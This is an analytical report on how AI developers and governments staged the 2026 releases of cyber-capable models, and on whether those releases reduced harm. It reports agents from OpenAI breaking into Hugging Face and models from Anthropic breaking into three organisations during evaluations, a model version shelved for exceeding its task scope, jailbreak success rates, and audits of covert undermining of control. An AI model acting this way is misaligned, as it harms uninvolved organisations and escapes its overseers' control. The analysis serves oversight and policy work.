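Axios called the two developers "kingmakers" because security companies increasingly compete on which models they can use. Organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview, and a company with a government affairs department is better at lobbying than a rural hospital. Formal applications reduce the advantage of knowing the right people, but they favour organisations such as large banks, which already have the background checks, managed devices and accredited testers that others would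 have to pay for. OpenAI also considers whether an applicant can strengthen the wider cyber security ecosystem, which a company with millions of customers will find easier to demonstrate.

Some of this bias is justified. If Microsoft fixes a flaw in Windows, the rural hospital benefits without applying for anything. The hospital gets no such help with its own badly configured network or with software that a local contractor wrote for it ten years ago.

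OpenAI says it uses objective criteria and wants to admit legitimate defenders "of all sizes", Help Net Security reported. In April it said it was expanding access to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, many more than Glasswing admitted. It is also backing a $1 billion programme to subsidise access for government agencies and essential services with limited resources. OpenAI's *Apply for Daybreak access credits* also invites nonprofits and open-source maintainers to apply, but does not guarantee that they will receive credits. Anthropic has offered $35 million in credits for securing open-source software, and its plan to put Mythos inside existing products could extend access to organisations that would not pass the vetting themselves.

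Applicants' experiences vary. According to AppSec Santa (2026), Anthropic's safeguards blocked a researcher in the morning, and the company approved the researcher's application that afternoon. In *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue*, a user of OpenAI's forum reports having Blue access for more than a month, losing it because of a fault at OpenAI, reapplying as instructed and then being told they might be ineligible. Support staff said they could not change the result. Nobody has confirmed the user's account, and neither case shows how applicants usually fare. To judge whether the criteria treat small organisations fairly, outsiders would need approval rates and waiting times by size of organisation, and the reasons for refusals.

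Other critics think the tiers are too strict even for users who are admitted. Security researchers told TechCrunch that the limits on Daybreak Blue put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models with the safeguards removed, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*. How serious this is depends on how far the open models lag behind. If attackers can already do something with a model they have downloaded, refusing to help a vetted defender do the same protects nobody. Developers could therefore test the best open models regularly and relax the lower tiers whenever those models catch up. This would help small defenders most, since they are the least likely to have access to a tier above Blue.

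## Who decides that a model moves to the next stage?

For most frontier models, the developer decides. It writes the conditions, runs many of the tests and judges the results. In 2026, the US government and several outside research groups joined the process, but they can usually only examine a model, not stop its release.

### How OpenAI decided to release GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks, has two levels for cyber security that trigger extra safeguards, "High" and "Critical". A model is Critical if it meets either of these conditions:

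- It can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems, and write working exploits for them, without human help.
- It can devise a new kind of attack on well-protected targets and carry it out from start to finish, given only a general goal.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, a model still in development. It had reached this conclusion the night before, according to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules, without waiting to confirm that the model had reached that level. Pausing at that point seems right, because a developer that waits for certainty has to keep working on a possibly dangerous model under the old controls.

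OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the tests. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can write exploits for known flaws. Astra might have seen some of those flaws in training, so OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. They were all in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs websites' code. Astra did much better than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol on this test, and it used two flaws that nobody had reported.

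Experts also tested Astra on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. It built one attack that ran commands on the computer when the browser opened a file, and another that gave an ordinary user administrator rights on the operating system. On 1 September, OpenAI classified Astra as Critical, its first model to reach that level.

The two conditions contain no numbers, unlike some of the gates in aviation. OpenAI's published examples cover one browser and one operating system, while the first condition requires "many" systems. OpenAI may have had more evidence, or it may have applied the condition cautiously. A developer in more of a hurry could have concluded from the same results that the model did not meet the condition.

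A Critical rating does not prevent release. It means that OpenAI must have stronger safeguards, both against people who misuse the model and against the model taking actions that nobody authorised. OpenAI compared Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on both:

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Refused disallowed cyber requests written to get around its safeguards | 59% | 91.5% |
| Tried to break into nearby security systems instead of solving its task | 56% | 0% |

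The first result means that the share of such requests that got past the model's own refusals fell from 41% to 8.5%. But an attacker can try more than once, and if each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, eight attempts would have a 51% chance of at least one success. OpenAI therefore also needs its other safeguards, which include filters outside the model and stricter limits for accounts it considers risky.

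OpenAI designed the second test after its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cyber evaluation in July. Both models took the test without their normal cyber safeguards. Astra's clean record is encouraging, but 100 clean tests would still be consistent with a failure rate of 3%. A test modelled on the July incident may also reveal little about other kinds of failure.

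OpenAI began releasing Astra on 3 September, 27 days after its first warning. In between, it delayed parts of the model's development and release to strengthen its safeguards. It limited the advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers at first and said vetted defenders would get access later. It also warned that the safeguards would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including tasks with no obvious connection to cyber security.

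Holding back some functions is better than approving or rejecting the whole model, because most users don't need to write exploits. But OpenAI does not identify the person or body that approved the release. A board committee of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit linked to the company, governs safety and security across OpenAI. OpenAI's account of the Astra decision does not mention the committee.

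### The release that OpenAI stopped

OpenAI planned to release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, to the public in October, but shelved it after internal tests found that the model did not reliably stay within the scope of its tasks. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* also notes this problem. The decision is probably the best evidence from 2026 that a developer's own gate can stop a product the developer wants to sell.

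The decision also shows why each version needs its own evidence. A month earlier, OpenAI had described Astra as its most aligned model to date, partly because it stayed within its authorised scope, but the next version failed to do so.

By late November, OpenAI was offering GPT-6.2 Astra. Without a published pass mark, outsiders cannot tell whether GPT-6.2 met a standard that GPT-6.1 had missed or OpenAI changed the standard. Companies that build on these models would want to know, because an agent that exceeds its scope could make payments or delete files that its user never mentioned. OpenAI could publish how often each version exceeded its scope, and the highest rate it would accept, without revealing the test.

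### How far do developers' gates differ?

Twelve companies published safety frameworks after a summit in Seoul in 2024. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored each of them on 65 weighted criteria, adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A framework got 0% on a criterion it did not mention and 100% on one it met to the highest standard. Vague promises such as "we may consider" scored lower than firm ones. One researcher scored most of the criteria and another scored those on governance, then two more checked the scores for consistency.

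Overall scores ranged from 8% to 34%, with a median of 18%. The table gives results for seven of the companies, with separate columns for risk analysis, which includes the thresholds, and governance, which includes who makes the decision. These are the two areas that matter most for a gate.

| Developer | Overall | Risk analysis | Governance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 21% | 49% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 28% | 35% |
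| Meta | 21% | 27% | 15% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 21% | 11% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 13% | 24% |
| xAI | 16% | 21% | 16% |
| Cohere | 8% | 5% | 7% |
| Median of all twelve | 18% | 17% | 20% |
| Best score on every criterion, combined | 51% | 28% | 75% |

A company that copied the best practice on every criterion would score 51%, almost three times the median. It would score 75% on governance but only 28% on risk analysis, and every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. So developers could learn from each other how to assign responsibility for a decision, but none of them has a good example of how to write the threshold.

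These scores measure what the companies wrote down, which may differ from what they do. Stelling and colleagues give the example of xAI, which promised to share evaluation results but released Grok 4 without a model card, the document that normally contains them. xAI had also put specific capability thresholds in a draft framework but removed them from the final version. Grok 4's results on cyber tests exceeded the draft thresholds.

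The benchmark is also deliberately demanding, and a low score is less surprising in a young industry than it would be in aviation. The researchers' organisation, SaferAI, had helped G42, one of the twelve companies, write its framework, which came third with 24%. The researchers disclose this and publish their reasons for every score, so readers can check whether they were too generous.

The frameworks also do not all cover the same risks. Most companies monitor between two and four kinds. Only Google DeepMind covered all four that the study suggests: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and AI that automates AI research. Cohere explicitly excluded the risk of models acting autonomously or copying themselves, because it considered the research on this too immature. One developer could therefore require a model to pass a gate for a risk that another developer has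 no gate for.

Several companies also measure risk relative to what their competitors have already released. This can be reasonable when a capability is already available elsewhere, but the standard can loosen a little with each release. If each developer releases a model 10% riskier than the riskiest one available, the risk more than doubles after eight releases, even though each release adds only 10%.

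Anthropic moved in this direction when it rewrote its policy in February 2026, after the study's assessment period had ended. In the previous version, it pledged to pause development if safeguards were inadequate. Under the new one, it would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic may be right that pausing alone would achieve little if a less careful company then took the lead. But the change makes its decisions about when to advance a model harder for customers to predict, because they now depend on how Anthropic sees its competitors as well as its own model.

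Work on common thresholds has made little progress. In 2024 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, analysed the elements that frameworks share, but did not score them. OpenAI says it is working with other companies on a common rating system for jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting around a model's safeguards. This would help developers compare how serious jailbreaks are, but they would still need to agree on which rating should block a release and how much time and computing power testers should have to look for jailbreaks.

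### The US government's preview

In June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which gives the federal government a voluntary part in the release of the most capable models. Under the order, published as the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), a release can go like this:

1. The developer asks the government whether its model is a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides, after consulting other officials, using classified cyber tests and a threshold that the government sets.
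2. If the model is covered, the developer gives the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
3. The developer and the government select trusted partners together, with the aim of protecting critical infrastructure.

The developer can then release the model to the public whenever it likes. The order sets no minimum length for the partners' stage and no test that a model must pass to leave it. It also rules out using these provisions to create a mandatory licence. The government therefore gets a stage of its own, but the order does not give it the power to decide when a model moves on. The detailed framework that agencies wrote under the order might contain conditions for moving on, but the White House has not published it.

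An earlier draft of the order had a 90-day window, according to Tom's Hardware. A longer preview gives officials more time for testing but can leave defenders less time. If a model is ready today and attackers will have an equivalent one in 120 days, a 30-day preview leaves the trusted partners 90 days to find and repair flaws in their software, while a 90-day preview leaves them only 30. Some government agencies could start repairs during the preview, but they can't patch private companies' products.

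The government also became more directly involved in 2026. An order took Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline for a time, and OpenAI previewed GPT-5.6 to about 20 approved partners before launching it in July. In late July, *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* (Hess, 2026) listed whether the scheme was truly voluntary among the open questions. A developer that has seen officials take a competitor's product offline may not feel free to decline a review, even if it is officially voluntary.

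Taking a model offline also differs from delaying it, because customers may already have built the model into their work and would then need a replacement the same day. If the government wants this power, it would help deployers to know in advance what could lead to its use, how much notice they would get and what evidence would be enough to restore the model.

### Should the government's framework be secret?

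The White House confirmed on 3 August that the framework was complete. The Next Web reported that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. On 4 August, Forlini (2026) wrote that the White House had no plans to publish the framework and that only a select group of companies would know the details. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported on 10 September that it was still unpublished, and this appeared to be true in early December as well.

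Some secrecy is easy to justify. If the government published its test questions, a developer could train a model to do badly on them and avoid being covered. Attackers could also use the results to learn which models are best at breaking into which systems. The order makes the testing process classified. The threshold is also classified, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026).

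The order does not make the framework classified, however. A White House official told Axios that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". That is a weaker argument for secrecy than the one for hiding the tests. The government could publish how a developer applies, how long each step takes, how officials choose partners and how many models they have reviewed without revealing the tests themselves.

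More than 25 organisations from the left and right asked the White House to publish the AI review framework in September. Stan (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that officials had shown it to selected technology companies and largely left out smaller and open-source developers. The organisations argue that this entrenches the biggest developers and leaves everyone else to work without knowing the rules.

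A small developer can ask the government whether its model is covered, and if the answer is no, it has nothing more to do. Most of the burden may well fall on large companies, because they make most of the models likely to be covered. But a small company has to raise money and promise launch dates before its model exists, and it may find out about a 30-day preview shortly before launch, while its larger competitors can plan for one. Open-weight developers have a particular reason to want the details, since they need to settle every question about a release before they publish.

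Officials also have a role in choosing the trusted partners, and they may know better than a developer which water companies or power networks are most exposed. The order also directs agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get access to cyber tools, including covered models where appropriate. Developers tend to miss these organisations when they choose partners themselves.

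However, early access is commercially valuable, and officials could favour companies with political connections. A security company left out of a group of 20 might lose customers to a competitor inside it. The company could not rely on the order to challenge the decision, because the order creates no right that anyone can enforce in court against the government. American officials may also give less attention to foreign organisations, even those that maintain software used by American hospitals. Published criteria and a list of the partners, released after the preview if necessary, would make favouritism easier to spot.

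### Evaluators inside OpenAI

Outside researchers have usually tested a model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late for some of the most serious risks. A developer may use a model internally for months before releasing it, and the Hugging Face incident arose during development. Safety also depends on the developer's monitoring and procedures, which an evaluator can't examine by sending requests to a finished model.

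This implies that a developer needs a gate before using a model internally, as well as one before release. But few outsiders could judge the earlier gate unless they worked inside the company.

In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four research organisations:

| Evaluator | What it examines | Terms |
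|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly undermine the developer's control, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| METR | Alignment and monitoring, with a focus on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Narrower than the assessment METR had proposed in October |
| Transluce | Gaps in the alignment tests that OpenAI runs on its models | Six weeks on site |
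| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, with some findings published |

The new evaluators can see some unreleased models, source code and training data, depending on the project. This is a clear improvement on the investigation after the Hugging Face incident, for which three outside researchers had a total of six days on site. They had so much material to review that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they considered much less reliable than people.

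The evaluators still have less access than employees do. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, objected that none of the evaluators could read OpenAI's internal messages and that only two seemed able to talk to employees. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also reports OpenAI's reply that no standards exist yet for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen the access over time. Evaluators can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list.

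Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) argues that an independent investigation would not let OpenAI decide so much of what the evaluators can examine. The magazine's parent company has sued OpenAI, but the article's description of these limits largely matches the evaluators' announcements.

The rules on publication are at least as important as those on access. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. OpenAI may also ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (thezvi) describes these terms and welcomes the programme, but concludes that it does not meet Altman's promise.

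In return, Apollo may explain what it could not assess and how any deletions affect its conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this right an essential part of the agreement. Readers of the final report should therefore be able to tell whether Apollo looked and found nothing or was not allowed to look, which a developer's own safety report seldom makes possible.

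None of the announced roles includes a veto over a release, and the timing would make one difficult. OpenAI released Astra, shelved its successor and offered another version within about three months, while Apollo's project alone takes four months. The evaluators' reports are therefore likely to be more useful for judging whether OpenAI's process is sound than for deciding whether it should release a particular model. OpenAI could give the evaluators a stronger role without a veto by agreeing to publish their objections before each release, along with its reasons for going ahead.

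### The White House accord

On 29 September, President Trump and six companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, whose AI business develops Grok. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes the accord's four layers: controls on the model, an internal team that checks them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that makes sure the company fixes any problems.

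CNA (2026) reported that officials met the companies on 3 December and agreed dates. Each company should form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce how it will introduce the controls by 31 December. It should have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027, and its board committee should aim to meet by then to review compliance.

So the companies' deadline for hiring auditors falls a month before their deadline for having standards to audit. The accord also names no common auditor or test method. Companies also choose their own financial auditors, but those auditors all work from published accounting rules, and investors can compare the results. Under the accord, one company's auditor might spend six weeks trying to break its safeguards while another's spends two days reading its policies, and both companies could report that they had passed an external audit.

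The signatories plan to meet regularly to develop common standards, which could solve this problem. They could start by agreeing on what every audit report must contain, such as the model versions tested, the hours spent, the auditor's access and the problems found. That would be much easier than agreeing on a pass mark, and it would let outsiders see how thorough each audit was.

### Duties under EU and state law

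Laws in the EU and California mostly require developers to write down their own conditions for moving a model to the next stage. The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks. These developers can demonstrate compliance by signing a code of practice, which requires them to send the EU's AI Office a framework that meets specified criteria. California's SB-53 requires large frontier developers to publish frameworks that also cover the models they use internally. A developer that breaks its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation.

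The European approach gives a regulator more influence over what a framework contains, while the Californian approach makes more information public. California's penalty also gives developers an incentive to make vague commitments, because a promise to "consider appropriate measures" is much harder to break than a promise to pause at a precise threshold. Stelling and colleagues note that it is still legally unclear what counts as a violation.

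The fine is small for a large company. A developer with annual revenue of $20 billion takes in $1 million about every 26 minutes, so a week's delay would cost far more than a single fine. The developer might worry more about a public finding that it had broken its own safety rules. States can also sue. California filed a case against OpenAI in November, and its attorney general cited the Hugging Face incident as one of 80 that showed a "loss of control".

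### Could competitors agree on a gate?

A common gate would reduce the pressure on each developer to release before its competitors. But competition law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to limit what they sell or to divide customers between them. If three developers agreed to withhold every model above some threshold until March, they might have a good safety reason, but customers would have fewer products to choose from and might pay more for them.

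The legal risk probably depends on what the companies agree on. A common way of measuring cyber capability leaves each company free to decide what to release and when, but a common release date or a joint list of customers who may have early access restricts that freedom. Incident reports fall in between, because a description of a fault can help everyone avoid it but may also reveal a competitor's plans.

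Developers can also use competition law as an excuse for doing nothing. They could instead ask the authorities for guidance on a specific proposal, or a government could set the threshold itself, so that the companies would not need an agreement with one another. But if only six large companies help the government write the threshold, smaller developers may not be able to afford to meet it. Publishing the draft and letting smaller developers comment on it would reduce this risk. It would also give the companies some evidence that they were agreeing on safety and not on how to share the market.

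## Did the staged releases of 2026 reduce harm?

The staged releases of 2026 probably reduced harm, but no published study has measured by how much. The restricted releases gave some defenders time to repair software before attackers could download a comparable model, and defenders fixed at least several hundred flaws in that time. To measure the reduction in harm, researchers would have to compare what happened with what would have happened if the developers had released the same models to everyone at once.

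Anthropic could have produced some evidence when it expanded Project Glasswing, its programme for defenders, in June. If it had admitted a random half of the new organisations then and the rest in September, researchers could have compared how many serious intrusions each group suffered over the summer. The comparison would have missed part of the benefit, because a fix to a widely used product protects both groups. It also wouldn't have shown what attackers would have done with the model.

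### How many flaws did Glasswing find and fix?

Anthropic reported that by 22 May, about six weeks after the launch, roughly 50 partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws in their own software. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high- or critical-severity. Several partners said they were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before. Anthropic did not say how many of the flaws partners had fixed. Its public dashboard leaves out partners' findings, so the 10,000 figure is hard to check.

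Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in Firefox in April, compared with about 420 over the previous 14 months, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. In *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview*, Mozilla's engineers credit both more capable models and their own better techniques for directing the models and filtering the results. Mozilla might therefore have achieved part of the increase with a public model.

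Anthropic itself scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects. By 22 May, Mythos Preview had flagged 23,019 possible flaws and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. Reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, had checked 1,752 of the 6,202 and found that 1,587 were real and 1,094 were high or critical. Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to the volunteers and companies that maintain the software, and they had patched 75. One of the patched flaws was in wolfSSL, a cryptography library that billions of devices use. The flaw would have let an attacker set up a convincing fake bank website.

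The next table covers open-source flaws of every severity. The November figures come from Anthropic's (2026) dashboard, and the May patch count comes from the Cloud Security Alliance.

| | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Share of reports with a known patch | 6% | 12% |

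Between the two dates, maintainers patched about three flaws a day, while Anthropic added about 21 reports a day. The number of reports without a known patch rose from about 1,500 to almost 4,500. At that patching rate, maintainers would need nearly four years to clear the existing reports.

However, many of these reports don't need a patch. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the 5,087 without an independent check, often because maintainers had asked for every report. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the file-transfer tool curl, received 45 reports. He analysed 34 and found that 19 were not vulnerabilities and six were real but of low severity. Some maintainers also fix flaws without announcing it, so Anthropic may miss some patches.

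### Can outsiders check the figures?

On 8 June, the security writer Bruce Schneier objected in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026) that maintainers had patched almost none of the flaws and that Anthropic was withholding the details. He called the data "fishy" and denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding vulnerabilities.

In its May update, Anthropic had already given reasons for the low number of patches. The software industry normally allows 90 days before publishing a flaw, or about 45 days after a patch if that comes sooner, and most of the reports were newer than that. Anthropic also acknowledged a shortage of people to check reports and write patches.

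Keeping quiet about an unpatched flaw is sensible, since a full description would help attackers. Mozilla usually keeps detailed bug reports private for several months even after a fix, to protect people who update late. But the need to protect users doesn't justify withholding the number of flaws that partners have fixed, because a total wouldn't help an attacker.

Anthropic now publishes a ledger with a digital fingerprint of each finding in open-source software, so that anyone can check the description it later releases against the fingerprint. Patrick Garrity examined this ledger for the security company VulnCheck in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026). In September the ledger listed 202 fixed flaws, while the dashboard reported 421. Claude had also overstated the danger. Among flaws rated by both Claude and the maintainer, Claude put 91.5% in the top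 two severity categories, compared with 51.3% for maintainers.

Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reports that the gap was wider in November, when the ledger listed 217 fixes and the dashboard listed 629. The ledger also contained 1,654 duplicates and 419 withdrawn findings. Anthropic did not answer the magazine's request for comment before publication. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that the company has stopped counting the duplicates among its reports, but it doesn't explain the difference in fixes. It also shows that the advertised 94.2% accuracy rate counts bugs as real even if they are duplicates or maintainers decide not to fix them, so the rate can include reports that help nobody.

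Schneier's complaint about secrecy is now weaker for open-source software but still applies to the partners' 10,000 flaws. His complaint about patches is still well supported, since seven in eight reports had no known patch in November.

He may also be right about finding flaws but not about the model as a whole. In SC Media's *More Mythos-like models are coming*, Drew Dennison, co-founder of the security company Semgrep, said that an open-weight model, GLM-5.2, had beaten Claude at detecting one common kind of access flaw. He thought Mythos stood out for its ability to turn a suspected flaw into a working exploit. If Dennison is right, there was good reason to restrict the model, because attackers need exploits more than defenders do. Defenders could also have found many of the same flaws with models that were already public.

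Anthropic reported in an update that business customers used Claude Opus 4.7, which was generally available, to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. It attributes much of the speed to companies fixing their own code, whereas open-source patches usually depend on volunteers. If that is right, who receives the findings affects the number of fixes at least as much as which model is used.

### Would attackers have used these flaws?

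Attackers ignore most published flaws. About 95,000 flaws received an official identifier in 2026, and around 200 entered the US government's list of flaws attackers are known to have exploited, according to Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026). If the same proportion applied to Glasswing's 629 known patches, the patches would have prevented attacks on only one or two flaws.

That estimate is probably too low. The official list includes only exploitation that somebody noticed, and Anthropic prioritised serious flaws in widely used software. More importantly, the proportion reflects a year in which most attackers had no model like Mythos. A general release might have let them exploit flaws that previously took too much skill or time.

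Garrity notes that attackers are exploiting almost none of the flaws found through Glasswing, and takes this as a reason to doubt the project's importance. But attackers would also exploit few of these flaws if defenders had fixed the dangerous ones in time. Researchers could distinguish between these explanations by checking whether attackers exploited similar flaws more often in software that Glasswing did not cover.

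### How long was the head start?

Anthropic's partners got Mythos Preview in early April. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April, according to a table from Epoch AI, a group that tracks AI progress. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested both models on a simulated attack on a company's network, which might take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview succeeded in six of ten attempts and GPT-5.5 in three, as Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026) reports. Only Mythos Preview completed a second simulated attack, on industrial controls.

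A rival came close within about two weeks. But GPT-5.5 had safeguards and OpenAI could close an attacker's account, so its release didn't necessarily end the defenders' advantage. An open-weight model is a more serious problem because nobody can withdraw it.

Three measurements suggest how long it usually takes for open-weight models to catch up with closed ones:

| Source | What it compared | Lag |
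|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General capability since January | 4 months on average |
| AISI, July 2026 | Two Chinese models on cyber tasks | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 on a cyber index | 6 to 7 months |

In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared the Chinese models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro with earlier closed models. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 performed like models released four months before it. On the simulated company network, it got only as far as a model released almost seven months before it. AISI considers the simulations weaker evidence because it has fewer of them. It also cautions that the same lag may not apply to the unusually large jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April.

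Whether four to seven months is enough depends on how long defenders take. Anthropic reported an average of two weeks to patch a serious flaw. This presumably covers only flaws that already had patches, so the average for all of them will be longer. Defenders also need time to check the finding beforehand and install the patch afterwards. Here are some illustrative cases, counting four months as 120 days and seven as 210:

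| Who has the flaw | Days to check it | Days to write the patch | Days to install it | Total | With a 4-month head start | With a 7-month head start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A browser maker with automatic updates | 5 | 14 | 14 | 33 | 87 days to spare | 177 days to spare |
| An open-source project with an active team | 45 | 14 | 45 | 104 | 16 days to spare | 106 days to spare |
| An open-source project with one busy volunteer | 45 | 90 | 45 | 180 | 60 days late | 30 days to spare |
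| A hospital that takes six months to install the active team's patch | 45 | 14 | 180 | 239 | 119 days late | 29 days late |

These totals assume the model finds the flaw on the first day of access. If it takes two months, the active team also misses the four-month deadline. Faster checking would help a good deal, since without the 45-day wait for the finding, a hospital would finish just within seven months.

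Glasswing's record looks more like the slower cases. Even if all 629 patches known on 2 November fixed flaws reported by 22 May, they would cover only 39% of the 1,596 reports made by then. About 1,100 of those reports had no independent check, and if half of these were wrong or duplicates, the share patched could be as high as 61%. Either way, many flaws were still open nearly seven months after the programme began.

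It is less clear whether attackers had an equivalent model by then. In August, the Chinese developer Z.ai announced GLM-5.3. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), it scored 84.5% on a test of finding known flaws, above Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. On a test of writing exploits, only those two scored higher among the models Z.ai tested. Z.ai gave it to selected security partners first but released the weights after only two weeks, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. An average Glasswing patch takes about two weeks to write, so this left no time to install one.

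Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a less dramatic picture, with its index putting GLM-5.3 at the level closed models had reached six to seven months earlier, which would be before Mythos Preview. I trust the independent index more than a developer's own scores, though for some flaws attackers don't need a model as good as Mythos. The blogger jyn thinks Glasswing and OpenAI's Daybreak did a lot of good, but argues that GLM-5.3 Flash, a smaller version, already lets almost anyone with some savings run attacks day and night.

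### When can a fix help attackers?

A patch shows attackers where the flaw was. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could turn published Firefox fixes into working attacks before the fixes reached users. It succeeded for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Anthropic got similar results with its own models on recent patches. Google and its security company Mandiant have also reported at least one real operation that no longer needs a person to turn a new patch into an attack, according to Help Net Security's *Week in review* (2026).

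Suppose attackers have a probability r of finding a flaw without help from a patch. If defenders publish the patch, attackers have a higher probability a of building an attack from it, but they can use it only against the share s of users who haven't installed the patch yet. Ignoring how long each exposure lasts, publishing reduces the expected share of exposed users if:

s × a < r

Suppose r is 10% and a is 50%. If only 5% of users are slow to update, as might be true of a browser, the patch reduces expected exposure from 10% to 2.5%. If 60% are slow, as might be true of hospital equipment, the patch raises it to 30% until more of them update. Withholding the patch for long is a poor solution because r rises as better models become available. Maintainers can do more by making updates automatic, or by giving operators of slow systems a way to block the attack before publishing the fix.

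There is already evidence that r is not small. The team behind OpenSSH, a tool for logging in to remote computers, has seen researchers independently discover several bugs that AI had already found, and now plans more frequent releases. Garrity also found 18 flaws listed in Anthropic's ledger that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them. If honest researchers keep finding the same flaws, attackers probably do too. Anthropic's unreported findings therefore protect nobody while they wait for review, and they would be valuable to a thief.

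Companies that install patches also have a growing workload. Hackaday reports that Microsoft had shipped more than 5,100 security fixes in 2026 by mid-November, including more than 1,400 in October, compared with an average of around 100 a month in 2025. Oracle moved from quarterly to monthly security updates, according to Help Net Security's *May 2026 Patch Tuesday forecast* (2026). A hospital with two technicians can't test all of these patches before installing them. For such an organisation, early access to a model that finds more flaws may be less useful than help choosing which patches to install first.

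### What could restricted release not contain?

According to a report reproduced in techyes' *Anthropic project glasswing cybersecurity* (2026), a data leak revealed Mythos Preview in March, before Anthropic was ready to announce it, and Anthropic attributed the leak to human error. The leak exposed information about the model but did not give outsiders access to it. To judge whether vetting worked, the public would also need to know how many approved accounts attackers had taken over and how many customers the developers had removed for misuse.

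Restricting one developer's model also doesn't restrict other tools. In August, researchers at the security company Dream found that attackers had used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government. Even the strictest vetting at Anthropic and OpenAI would not have prevented the attack.

The best-known AI security incident of 2026, the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, happened during testing. In July, Anthropic also disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during misconfigured evaluations. No outside customer was using the models in these tests, so limiting the number of customers could not have prevented the break-ins. The affected organisations had not agreed to take part at any stage.

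Developers could still test in stages, starting with a few agents that cannot reach real systems and adding more agents or tools only after confirming that the isolation works. An outside evaluator could check the isolation before each increase.

The Hugging Face incident also shows that restricting access to models can hinder defenders. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. A critic quoted in the same article considers this overstated, because a ransomware group can change tactics within a week and a hospital can't. Who is right seems to depend on the victim, since Hugging Face had engineers who could use a downloaded model during an attack and few hospitals could do the same.

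### What did the restrictions cost?

Organisations outside Glasswing could not use a model of this class for defence until the public release of Fable 5, about nine weeks after the programme launched. Besides finding flaws, Mythos Preview helped one partner bank stop a fraudulent transfer of $1.5 million after an attacker took over a customer's email account. A bank outside the programme might have missed a similar fraud, though Anthropic doesn't show that the partner's existing systems would have missed this one.

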